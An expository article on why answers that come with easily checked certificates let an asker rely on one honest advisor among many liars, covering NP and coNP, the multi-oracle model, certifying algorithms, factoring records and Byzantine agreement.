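# Why one honest advisor can be enough when answers are easy to check

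## What makes an answer easier to check than to find?

A person who cannot work out the answer to a question can ask several advisors and compare their replies. If some advisors may lie and the replies come without evidence, the usual remedy is a vote, which is reliable only when honest advisors outnumber liars. But some answers can come with evidence that is easy to check. For those, one honest advisor can be enough, because the person asking can judge the evidence regardless of who sent it. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

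The *asker* is the person who asks the question, has limited time or skill, and decides what to accept. An *advisor* is any person, program or server that offers an answer. An *honest advisor* can produce the correct answer with its evidence, does so, and gets the reply through to the asker. A *liar* may send anything, coordinate with other liars, and know far more than the asker. A *certificate* is the evidence attached to an answer, and a *checker* is the procedure that accepts or rejects it.

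Sudoku is a small example. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or so. Every row, column and box must contain each digit once, and the printed clues must still be in place. The completed grid is the certificate for the statement "this puzzle has a solution", and the checker is this list of comparisons.

### Completeness and soundness

Write $x$ for the statement the asker wants to settle and $w$ for whatever an advisor sends in support of it. The checker is a procedure $V(x, w)$ that accepts or rejects. It is *complete* if every true statement has some certificate that it accepts:

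$$x \text{ true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } w \text{ with } V(x,w) = \text{accept}.$$

It is *sound* if nothing an advisor could send gets a false statement past it:

$$x \text{ false} \;\Rightarrow\; V(x,w) = \text{reject for every } w.$$

Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. The work lies in having both at once, in a procedure the asker can afford to run. (Some checkers make random choices and are sound only up to a small stated probability of error.)

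If a sound checker accepts $w$, the statement is true, but a rejection rules out only that particular $w$. For example, a completed Sudoku grid with two sevens in one row is wrong, but the puzzle may still have a solution.

### What it costs to find two primes

Factoring shows how much harder an answer can be to find than to check. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product is slow, and the RSA encryption scheme of 1977 depends on this difference. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a public challenge. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a number on the list with 260 decimal digits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the job took about 4,900 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day),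 worth roughly $414,000 at the prices Lu assumed. Many chips ran at once, so it finished in about two weeks. Cognition's Devin AI coding agents helped write and tune the software.

The method was the general number field sieve, an old algorithm that looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target number $N$. For $N = 91$, the squares $10^2 = 100$ and $3^2 = 9$ work because they differ by 91, so $91 = (10-3)(10+3) = 7 \times 13$. Nobody finds such a pair by chance for a 260-digit number. Lu's programs first collected 13.85 billion partial relations between numbers, which took 3,813 of the GPU-days, and then solved a system with about 656 million rows to combine some of them into squares.

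Checking a claimed factor takes one division. Lu posted a 130-digit number and claimed that it divides RSA-260. Anyone who had both numbers could divide and see that nothing was left over, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. Multiplying the two factors and comparing the product with RSA-260 works equally well. Neither check depends on how Lu found the factor. Lu joked at first about having used pencil and paper, and the magazine guessed that the method was trial division by randomly chosen primes and that AI had probably played no part. Lu's technical write-up, six days after the discovery, showed that both guesses were wrong.

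The record was broken before the end of the month. Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026) reports that the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896 in September, with help from the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips. The names are confusing because, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*, some give the number's length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 862 bits, so RSA-896 is the larger number.

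The gap also widens as the numbers grow. The running time of the sieve is about

$$\exp\!\left(\left((64/9)^{1/3}+o(1)\right)(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

which, as Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, put it, grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of bits and faster than any polynomial. If one drops the small correction term $o(1)$, the formula puts a 2,048-bit key of the kind in everyday use at something like a hundred billion times the work of RSA-260. Multiplying the factors together by the schoolbook method would take about six times as long as before.

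### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. They prefer yes-or-no questions, but many other questions can be turned into these. For example, someone who wants the factors of $N$ can ask "does $N$ have a divisor between 2 and $k$?" and find a divisor by repeatedly halving the range.

*P* is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length. *NP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates with a sound and complete polynomial-time checker, where "short" again means polynomial in the length of the input. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. (A nine-by-nine Sudoku is strictly speaking one finite puzzle.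 The problem in NP is the version with grids of any size.)

Graph colouring is a standard example. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and the question is whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The points might be exams, the edges pairs of exams with a student in common, and the colours three time slots. A proposed timetable is the certificate. With 100 exams, there are at most 4,950 pairs to check, but about $5 \times 10^{47}$ ways to assign the slots. Some methods are faster than trying every assignment, but none is known to run in polynomial time. Three-colouring is also *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

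Suppose the true answer is "no" and the exams do not fit. An honest advisor then has no obvious proof to send, because even a million failed attempts at a timetable don't show that none exists. Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates form the class *coNP*, and nobody has shown that three-colouring belongs to it. If someone did, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

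Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Its length was 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check this by adding up the distances, so the tour is a certificate for the claim "there is a tour this short". Proving that no shorter tour exists required evidence about every competing route. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, 69 fewer than Helsgaun's. They proved that his tour was the shortest only in May 2004, after a computation that would have taken about 85 years on a single machine.

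### Certificates for both answers

Some problems have short certificates for both yes and no answers. Graph colouring is one of them when two colours are allowed instead of three. If two colours are enough, a valid colouring proves it. If they are not, the graph contains a cycle with an odd number of edges (a triangle is the smallest example), and that cycle proves it. Two colours would have to alternate around the cycle, but with an odd number of edges the last point gets the same colour as the first, which is next to it.

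A simple procedure always finds either a two-colouring or an odd cycle. It paints any point red, its neighbours blue, their unpainted neighbours red, and so on, then repeats this for each separate piece of the graph. If every edge joins points of different colours, the colouring is the certificate. If some edge joins two points of the same colour, the procedure traces the edges along which the paint spread back from both points until the two paths meet. These paths and the edge form an odd cycle. The asker can therefore demand evidence for either answer, and an advisor has no excuse for answering "no" without it.

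Factoring is another example. The factorisation $7 \times 13$ shows that 91 has no divisor between 2 and 6, provided the asker can confirm that 7 and 13 are prime. Confirming that a large number is prime used to require a separate certificate. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), researchers placed primality testing in NP in the mid-1970s, and three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time test in 2002.

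Some optimisation problems have solutions that are easier to check than the Swedish tour. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that linear programming and, more generally, convex optimisation come with certificates that a solution is the best possible. For example, suppose the asker wants to make $x + y$ as large as possible while $x + 2y \le 4$ and $2x + y \le 5$. An advisor offers $x = 2$, $y = 1$, for a total of 3. To show that nobody can do better, the advisor adds the two constraints, which gives $3x + 3y \le 9$, so $x + y \le 3$. The asker can check this addition without looking at any other candidate. In a large problem the certificate is a list of multipliers for the constraints, and a phone may be able to check a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

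### Certifying algorithms

Programmers can build this into ordinary software by writing a *certifying algorithm*, which returns each output with a certificate that the output is correct for the given input. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues set out the general theory in a 2011 survey. According to the summary in *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), they say it should be easy to see why a valid certificate proves the output correct, and easy to check that a given certificate is valid, preferably in time proportional to the size of what the checker has to read. In the formal version in *GraphTrials* (2024), the checker takes the input, the output and the witness (another word for certificate). This is the same as $V(x, w)$, where the statement $x$ is "the output for this input is $y$".

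*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor as its example. Given 252 and 198, the program returns 18 along with the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy $4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$. The asker can verify the answer without knowing how the program works, by checking that 18 divides 252 and 198 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

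Here the advisor is a program and the concern is bugs rather than lies, but a checker catches both in the same way. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that the developers of one large algorithm library adopted the practice around 1995 and reimplemented all its algorithms to follow it. They argued that the checkers were simple enough to be evidently correct. The 2013 framework goes further and uses theorem-proving software to prove that the checkers are correct.

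A certificate can also shift effort between the party that produces it and the party that checks it. Programs that search for solutions to large sets of logical conditions often have to show that no solution exists, which they do by outputting a proof. The 2021 paper on graph isomorphism notes that the early proof formats were very easy to check but much harder to produce, while the later ones are easy to produce but harder to check.

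### Where the gap narrows or reverses

Some answers, unlike a Sudoku solution, take as long to check as to find, or longer. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Following somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take much longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. People disagree about whether checking is generally easier than finding.

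Wei also observes that preparation can widen the gap between finding an answer and checking it. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition answer, and a good set of test cases makes it quick to check a program. The key settles the final answer, but only because someone has already found it. Tests are less conclusive because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input that nobody tried, so they are reliable only to the extent that they cover what matters. Wei's example of a website has the same limitation. The site takes a team years to build, and a layperson can quickly see that it is working, but a quick visit shows only that the pages load, not whether the passwords are safe.

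Wei is interested in training AI, where a quick and reliable check on each attempt provides something to optimise. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is roughly right, AI advisors should improve fastest on questions where the asker least needs to trust them, because the answers are easy to check.

### How firm is the asymmetry?

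Nobody has proved that finding is ever harder than checking under these definitions. This is the P versus NP question, which was still open at the start of December 2026. In June of that year, the field had no viable approach to it, according to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In November, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about computing with additions and multiplications. That result does not by itself imply P ≠ NP, but the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote afterward that for the first time a proof of P ≠ NP felt as if it might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

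A stronger belief about the gap has already fallen. In the problem 3-SAT the input is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each of the form "at least one of these three holds". An assignment of values is the certificate, and there are $2^n$ assignments to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, said that no algorithm could get below $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Lance Fortnow's post "The Exponential Time Refutation", on the blog that Fortnow and Gasarch write together, covered the news that week. The new algorithms, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state the bound, run in

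$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. So 3-SAT is easier than most of the field had believed, but the exponent is only slightly smaller than $n$. Brunner and colleagues show that a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, is untouched and can support many of the same conclusions about other problems.

The refutation has no practical effect yet. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the proved bound beats the best earlier methods. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, a formula with as many conditions as variables would need about $2^{420}$ conditions, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. The threshold for 3-SAT in general is far higher.

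Whether advisors are worth consulting depends partly on whether P equals NP. If P = NP and the asker has an algorithm that is fast in practice, the asker can find the certificates alone and doesn't need advisors for such questions. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a proof of P = NP need not supply such an algorithm. If P ≠ NP, any asker limited to polynomial time must fail on some inputs of every NP-complete problem, and an advisor with more computing power or more luck can help. But P ≠ NP is a statement about the worst inputs, so proving it would not show that any particular puzzle is hard.

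Accepting a checked answer is safe regardless of how hard the answer is to find. Soundness means that a false statement has no certificate the checker would accept, so even a liar with unlimited computing power cannot produce one. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI lab had found a way to factor integers in polynomial time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper Anthropic then published had nothing to do with RSA. If the rumours had been true, RSA messages would have been at risk of being read, but a pair of factors that multiply to the right number would have been as good a proof as before.

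An asker can check a factorization by multiplying the two factors, without trusting the advisor or assuming that any computation is hard. Accepting an answer because a trusted advisor digitally signed it requires both. The signature is evidence of who sent the message, and forged signatures that pass the check exist, though they are very hard to find.

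## Why does one correct certificate defeat any number of liars?

If two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a given number, they prove that it is composite, whoever sends them. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) studied what an asker can learn from advisors when almost all of them may be lying. They compare the asker to a judge with little time who hears two lawyers, both of whom know the case in detail. One lawyer wants to help the judge learn the facts, because that lawyer's client would then win. The other wants to mislead the judge, who doesn't know which is which.

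In the *multi-oracle model* of Feige and colleagues, the asker can do only polynomial work and consults $n$ advisors with unlimited computing power. Up to $t$ of them may be liars, where $t$ is at least half of $n$ but smaller than $n$. If fewer than half could lie, a majority vote would be enough, so Feige and colleagues leave that case aside. The liars can break cryptosystems, forge signatures and work out in advance how the asker will react to every message. The asker knows that at least one advisor is honest, but not which one.

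### The protocol and its proof

Suppose the asker wants to know whether a statement $x$ from a problem in NP, such as "these exams fit into three time slots", is true. The protocol has four steps.

1. The asker sends $x$ to every advisor and asks for a certificate.
2. An honest advisor sends a valid certificate if there is one, and an empty reply if there is none. A liar sends anything.
3. The asker runs the checker $V$ on each reply.
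4. If at least one reply passes, the asker answers "yes". If none passes, the asker answers "no".

The asker always gets the right answer. If $x$ is true, there is a certificate that the checker accepts, because the checker is complete. The honest advisor finds this certificate and sends it, so at least one reply passes and the asker answers "yes". If $x$ is false, the checker rejects every possible reply because it is sound, so the asker answers "no".

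Only the first half of the proof uses the honest advisor. The second half relies on soundness and assumes nothing about the advisors, so it holds even if they all lie. The table gives the asker's answer in each situation.

| | At least one advisor is honest | Every advisor is a liar |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ is true | "yes" (correct) | "yes" if some liar sends a valid certificate, otherwise "no" (wrong) |
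| $x$ is false | "no" (correct) | "no" (correct) |

The only possible mistake is a wrong "no", so the asker can rely on a "yes" without trusting anyone. To rely on a "no", the asker has to believe that at least one of the advisors was honest.

The proof does not depend on the number of liars, because the asker's answer depends only on whether at least one reply passes the check. Liars can add replies but cannot remove any, so if one reply is a valid certificate, any number of bad ones leave the answer unchanged. If $x$ is false, no reply passes, however many liars try. Each additional liar only makes the asker run the checker once more, whereas in a vote each would cancel an honest advisor.

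Feige and colleagues point out that the same protocol works for coNP, where "no" answers have certificates. The asker requests a counterexample, answers "no" if a valid one arrives, and otherwise answers "yes".

### A valid certificate from a liar

A valid certificate from a liar proves an answer just as well as one from an honest advisor, whether the liar sent it by mistake, out of mischief, or in the hope that the asker would distrust it because of its source. Soundness covers every possible reply, and $V$ does not take the sender's name, motive or method as input. So once a reply has passed, the asker gains nothing by learning who sent it.

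This also means that the asker does not need to know who sent which reply. Feige and colleagues distinguish a network in which the asker has a separate line to each advisor from a broadcast network, in which the replies arrive as an unordered, anonymous set. The NP protocol works equally well on both. (Their protocol for harder problems, which questions advisors over many rounds, needs substantial changes when the replies are anonymous.)

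A liar who wants the asker to reject a true statement cannot send a valid certificate, because that would prove the statement, and anything else fails the check. The liar can succeed only if every other advisor also withholds a valid certificate, which an honest advisor would not do.

### What silence means

Normally the lack of a certificate proves nothing, since an advisor who sends none may be lazy, incompetent or lying. But once the asker knows that one advisor is honest, the lack of a valid reply proves that no timetable exists, because the honest advisor would have found one and sent it.

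With 100 exams and ten advisors, the asker reaches this conclusion after comparing at most $10 \times 4{,}950 = 49{,}500$ pairs of exams, without searching through the possible timetables. Feige and colleagues remark that in their model the asker is never left in doubt, because every protocol ends by showing whether the statement is true.

That certainty is only as good as the asker's grounds for believing in the honest advisor. Suppose the asker initially gives $x$ a probability $\pi$ of being true, and thinks that the group includes an honest advisor with probability $h$, regardless of whether $x$ is true. Suppose also that liars never send a valid certificate. If no valid reply arrives, the probability that $x$ is true after all is

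$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 1/2$, this probability is 1 in 11 when $h = 0.9$ and about 1 in 100 when $h = 0.99$. If $h = 0$, the formula gives $\pi$, so the silence of a group of known liars carries no information. A valid certificate raises the probability to 1 for any value of $h$.

The paper's title refers to a variant with one honest advisor, where an adversary can block or alter the messages and only some get through intact. The asker repeats the question until at least one intact reply has almost certainly arrived, then treats the replies as if they came from different advisors. If each reply independently has a one-in-ten chance of arriving intact, the chance that all of 100 replies are spoiled is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. A certificate that passes is still conclusive, but if none passes, that is very strong evidence, not proof, that no valid certificate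 exists.

### Is 2^67 − 1 prime?

Marin Mersenne claimed in the seventeenth century that $2^{67}-1$ is prime. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, without finding its factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903 at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. As the story goes, he walked to the board without a word, worked out $2^{67}-1$, multiplied the two factors on another board, and sat down to a standing ovation. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, takes this account from a 1951 book by Eric Temple Bell, so the details may be embellished. Cole would not have needed to speak, though, since the audience could check his factors by following the multiplication.

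Suppose an asker puts the question to ten advisors. Nine reply that the number is prime. The tenth sends

$$193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

The certificate here supports the answer "no, it is not prime", so the asker uses the coNP version of the protocol. The checker verifies that both factors are larger than 1 and that their product equals $2^{67}-1$. Without the first condition, the checker would be unsound, because a liar could "prove" any prime composite by writing it as 1 times itself.

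The asker doubles 1 sixty-seven times and subtracts 1, which gives 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Multiplying the two proposed factors by hand, one with nine digits and the other with twelve, takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The result is the same 21-digit number, so $2^{67}-1$ is not prime. The other nine advisors may have sent long arguments, signed testimonials or a reference to Mersenne, but the asker doesn't need to read any of it because it doesn't affect whether the product is right.

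If a tenth liar replaces the honest advisor and also says "prime", the asker receives ten replies with no factors and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The asker cannot detect the mistake from the replies, because ten honest advisors asked about $2^{61}-1$, which is prime, would also say "prime" and give no factors. The asker has to know from some other source whether an honest advisor is present.

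If the tenth liar sends false factors, the asker isn't misled, because multiplying them gives the wrong number. Changing the first factor to 193,707,723, for example, makes the product end in 1 instead of 7. If the tenth liar sends Cole's factors, the asker gets the right answer even with no honest advisor in the group.

Lucas would have been an awkward case. In 1890 an advisor who knew Lucas's result could have said, truthfully and with good reason, that the number is composite. But this advisor would have had no factors to send, so under this protocol the asker would have ignored the reply and wrongly answered "prime". Telling the truth is not enough to make an advisor honest in the sense of the proof. (The difficulty has gone for this number. MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes that a computer now finds the factors in a few seconds.)

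The asker could also demand evidence from the nine, since prime numbers have short certificates too. The asker would then accept either answer only with a valid certificate, and say "I don't know" if no advisor gives one. An honest advisor will always provide one. Without an honest advisor, the asker may end up with no answer, but never with a wrong one. For problems in both NP and coNP, then, the asker doesn't have to infer an answer from a lack of evidence.

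### Advisors without a promise

Uwe Schöning studied a cautious asker of this kind a few years before the multi-oracle model. *Relativized Helping Operators* (Cintioli, 2005) describes the idea as a machine solving a problem with help from a human operator, who answers its questions from knowledge, experience and intuition. Good answers should speed the machine up, but it should still get the right result if the operator is wrong or somebody less competent takes over.

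Schöning's formal version replaces the operator with an *oracle*, a source that a program can query at any point and that replies in one step. A program is *robust* if its final answers are the same with every oracle, including one that always lies. An oracle *helps* a robust program if the program runs in polynomial time on every input when it uses that oracle. The oracle gives *one-sided help*, a notion Ker-I Ko introduced in 1987, if the program is fast whenever the correct answer is "yes" but may be slow otherwise.

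A robust program for exam timetabling could ask the oracle for the slot of the first exam, then the slot of the second, and so on until it has a full timetable. It then checks the timetable and answers "yes" if no two clashing exams share a slot. If the check fails, it tries every possible assignment. A proof in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, by Arvind, Kobler and Schuler, uses the same two stages. It searches for a certificate with the oracle's help, then searches exhaustively if that fails. The timetabling program is never wrong. With a good oracle, it is fast when a valid timetable exists, but when none exists, it has to run the exhaustive search even with a perfect oracle.

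Ko proved that the problems for which one-sided help is possible are exactly those in NP. The timetabling program shows why every NP problem qualifies. For the other direction, take any robust program that quickly answers "yes" on a true statement $x$ with the help of some oracle, and write down the oracle's replies during that run. This list is a certificate. Anyone can repeat the run in polynomial time by reading the replies from the list. If $x$ were false, no list could lead the program to answer "yes", because a robust program is right whatever it hears. (The checker also has to make sure that repeated questions get the same reply, so that the list could have come from a real oracle.)

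By Schöning's theorem, the problems for which an oracle can help on every input are exactly those in both NP and coNP. If the program is fast on both "yes" and "no" inputs, a list of the oracle's replies can certify either answer. Conversely, if both answers have certificates, the program can ask the oracle for one of each kind and stop as soon as one passes. *Revisiting a result of Ko* (Cintioli and Silvestri, 1997) describes the problems in both classes but not in P as a narrow and little-known domain, and says this led Ko to look at one-sided help. The yes-or-no form of factoring is probably one of these problems.

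So an asker who assumes nothing about the advisors can use them to get quick answers wherever a certificate exists. If the asker is promised that one advisor is honest, it can also get quick answers that have no certificate. When no valid timetable arrives, the robust program starts an exhaustive search, while the asker in the multi-oracle model relies on the promise and answers "no". If all the advisors lie, that asker is fast but may be wrong, while the robust program is slow but correct.

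A recent result in machine learning illustrates how much work the promise of one honest advisor can save. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, 2025) considers a learner who must choose the better of two models that it can query but not look inside. The learner can look up correct outputs, but should do so as rarely as possible. It has two advisors, and only one is honest. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the learner needs just one lookup to choose a model whose loss is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the better model's. With a single advisor who may be lying, it would need to look up the correct output at almost every point.

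*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) compares instance checkers with selectors. An *instance checker* tests whether one program, which may be faulty, is right on a particular input. A *selector* receives two programs, knows that at least one of them is right on every input, and has to find the correct answer. Both may make random choices and ask many questions. Any problem with an instance checker also has a selector, because the selector can test one program and switch to the other if the test fails. Hirahara found selectors for the hardest problems in a very large class called $\mathrm{EXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, which have no instance checkers unless two classes that seem different are equal. A selector for two programs also works for a larger group. It repeatedly takes two programs that disagree and drops one, until all those left give the same answer.

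### Taking the best valid submission

In many problems, the asker wants the best solution, not just a valid one, such as the shortest route, the cheapest schedule, or the largest set of compatible bookings. The asker can usually check that a proposed route visits every town and add up its length, but cannot easily tell whether a shorter one exists. With one honest advisor, the asker only needs to discard the invalid submissions, score the rest, and keep the best.

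Write $f(w)$ for the score of a solution $w$, with higher scores better, and let $w^*$ be a valid solution with the highest possible score. Suppose the honest advisor submits $w^*$, and let $\hat{w}$ be the submission that the asker keeps. Since $w^*$ is valid, it passes the check and is among the submissions the asker compares, so $f(\hat{w}) \ge f(w^*)$. Since $\hat{w}$ also passed the check and the checker is sound, $\hat{w}$ is a valid solution, and no valid solution scores higher than the optimum, so $f(\hat{w}) \le f(w^*)$. Therefore

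$$f(\hat{w}) = f(w^*).$$

Whatever the liars send, an invalid solution fails the check and a poor one scores worse than $w^*$. The asker may end up keeping a liar's solution, but only if it is as good as the honest advisor's. The asker has to compute the scores rather than rely on labels, because otherwise a liar could label a 900-kilometre tour "700 kilometres" and beat an honest tour of 800.

After Keld Helsgaun found his tour of Sweden, researchers needed more than a year to prove that no tour was shorter. If somebody could have promised at the start that one of the submitted tours was optimal, the asker could have skipped that proof, added up the lengths and picked the shortest. But nobody knew enough at the time to make that promise.

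When the guarantee fails, the damage is smaller than it was for $2^{67}-1$. If the best advisor submits a valid solution that falls 2% short of the optimum, the asker keeps something at least that good but can't claim it is the best possible. A liar who submits a valid solution can only improve the result. A yes-or-no question has no such middle ground. The NP protocol is a special case of this rule with only two scores, 1 for a valid certificate and 0 for an empty reply.

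The rule also works when the advisors can only answer yes or no. Hirahara's example is a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables. Each assignment can be written as a string of 1s (true) and 0s (false), and the strings ranked as numbers. The asker wants to know whether a certain digit of the largest string that satisfies the formula is a 1, and has two advisors, one of them honest. The asker asks both about every digit, which gives two complete strings. If the strings agree on the digit in question, that digit is correct. If they differ there, the asker tests whether the larger string satisfies the formula. If it does, it is the right string, because the smaller one cannot be the largest that satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the advisor who gave it lied, and the other string is right.

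Take the condition "exactly one of the three variables is true", which 100, 010 and 001 satisfy. The honest advisor's digits spell out 100. If the liar's spell out 110, the asker tests 110, sees that two variables are true, and accepts 100 without testing it. If the liar's spell out 010, the asker tests 100, which passes. In both cases the asker checks only whether one string satisfies the formula, and relies on the promise that one advisor is honest as evidence that no string larger than 100 satisfies it.

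This allows the asker to settle some questions for which neither answer has a known short certificate, such as "does the shortest tour have an odd length?" A tour of odd length doesn't prove that the answer is "yes", since there might be a shorter one of even length, and "no" has the same problem. But an asker with one honest advisor can take the shortest valid tour offered and check whether its length is odd. The shortest tour of the Swedish towns had length 855,597, so the answer is "yes". Questions like this belong to a class called $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, which contains every question that a polynomial-time program could decide if it could use a perfect solver for NP problems. Hirahara used the largest-string rule to show that two advisors, one of them honest, are enough for the whole class, even if the asker has to fix all the questions in advance.

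The complexity class $\mathrm{S}_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ covers what a judge can decide from one round of written arguments. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) describes two lawyers who argue for opposite answers and cannot see each other's briefs. A problem is in the class if the lawyer on the right side always has a brief that wins, whatever the other lawyer submits. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) calls such a brief an irrefutable certificate. The class contains NP, because the judge can check the "yes" lawyer's certificate and ignore the other brief. It also contains coNP and $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$. For the odd-length question, each lawyer submits a tour and the judge goes by the shorter one.

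Oliver Korten and Toni Pitassi recently defined a complexity class, $\mathrm{L}_2^{\mathrm{P}}$, that also captures the rule of taking the best valid submission. As Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2026) explains, the judge must rank all possible arguments in a single order, so that if one argument beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. The best argument wins. Korten and Pitassi showed that the class lies between $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ and $\mathrm{S}_2^{\mathrm{P}}$. Nobody has proved that the three classes are equal, but they would be under standard assumptions about how much programs can do without randomness, which most complexity theorists believe. In that case, a judge who reads two briefs once can decide exactly the problems in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$. Feige and colleagues reach a class that is probably much larger,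 PSPACE, by letting the asker question the advisors over many rounds.

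## How many honest advisors are needed when answers cannot be checked?

An asker who gets no certificates and cannot check the answers can be sure of the truth only if honest advisors outnumber liars. Suppose four advisors answer a yes-or-no question, and up to two of them may lie. A and B say "yes", while C and D say "no". The true answer could be "yes", with C and D lying, or "no", with A and B lying. The asker receives the same four replies in both cases, so any rule that turns replies into an answer gives the same result in both and is wrong in one of them.

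Randomizing the rule doesn't help. If the asker answers "yes" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second, and one of these is at most 1/2. The asker could guarantee a probability of 1/2 by tossing a coin, without consulting anyone. Follow-up questions don't help either, because the liars in each world can answer exactly as they would if they were the honest pair in the other world.

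The same argument works for $n$ advisors whenever the number of possible liars, $t$, is at least half of $n$. The replies can then split evenly (or as nearly as an odd $n$ allows), and either side is small enough to consist entirely of liars. With fewer possible liars, a majority vote is always right. Even if the asker knows that most of the advisors are liars, they can't rely on the minority, because liars can also tell the truth.

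A certificate for "yes" makes the two worlds look different, because A and B can send one that passes a sound check in the first world but not in the second.

### Three generals and one traitor

If honest advisors must also agree with one another, they need more than a simple majority. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

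With three generals, one traitor makes this impossible. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". Now suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes this on. Lieutenant 1 hears the same two messages in both cases. He must attack in the first case because the commander is loyal, so he also attacks in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats in the second case, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. Lamport and colleagues show that if the generals can send only unsigned messages, coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals.

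Lamport and colleagues solve the problem for any number of traitors by using signatures that nobody can forge. A treacherous lieutenant can no longer invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs conflicting orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is the traitor. But a signature proves only who gave an order, not whether attacking is a good idea. To decide whether to attack, they suggest a majority vote on the generals' opinions, which a majority of traitors would win even with signatures.

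### Storing a value on unreliable servers

The same effect appears when a storage system keeps copies of a value on several servers to survive failures. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) works out how many servers the system needs if up to $f$ may be faulty in any way, including by coordinating their lies. A writer sends each new value to the servers with a timestamp, and a reader collects replies and tries to identify the latest value. Messages between correct parties always arrive eventually, but the delay has no limit, so nobody can tell a crashed server from a slow one.

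For ordinary data, Malkhi and Reiter need at least $4f+1$ servers, which is nine for $f=2$. The writer can wait for only seven acknowledgements, because the two faulty servers may never reply. If the faulty servers do reply, two correct ones may not have the new value yet. The reader can also wait for only seven replies, and may miss two of the servers that are up to date. In the worst case, the seven replies are

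- two from correct servers that still have the old value,
- two from faulty servers, which can send anything,
- three from correct servers that have the new value.

The reader considers only values that at least three servers report with the same timestamp, since two liars can't produce three matching reports. Of these, it takes the one with the latest timestamp. With eight servers, as few as two up-to-date replies might arrive, and the reader could not distinguish them from two liars' reports of an invented value.

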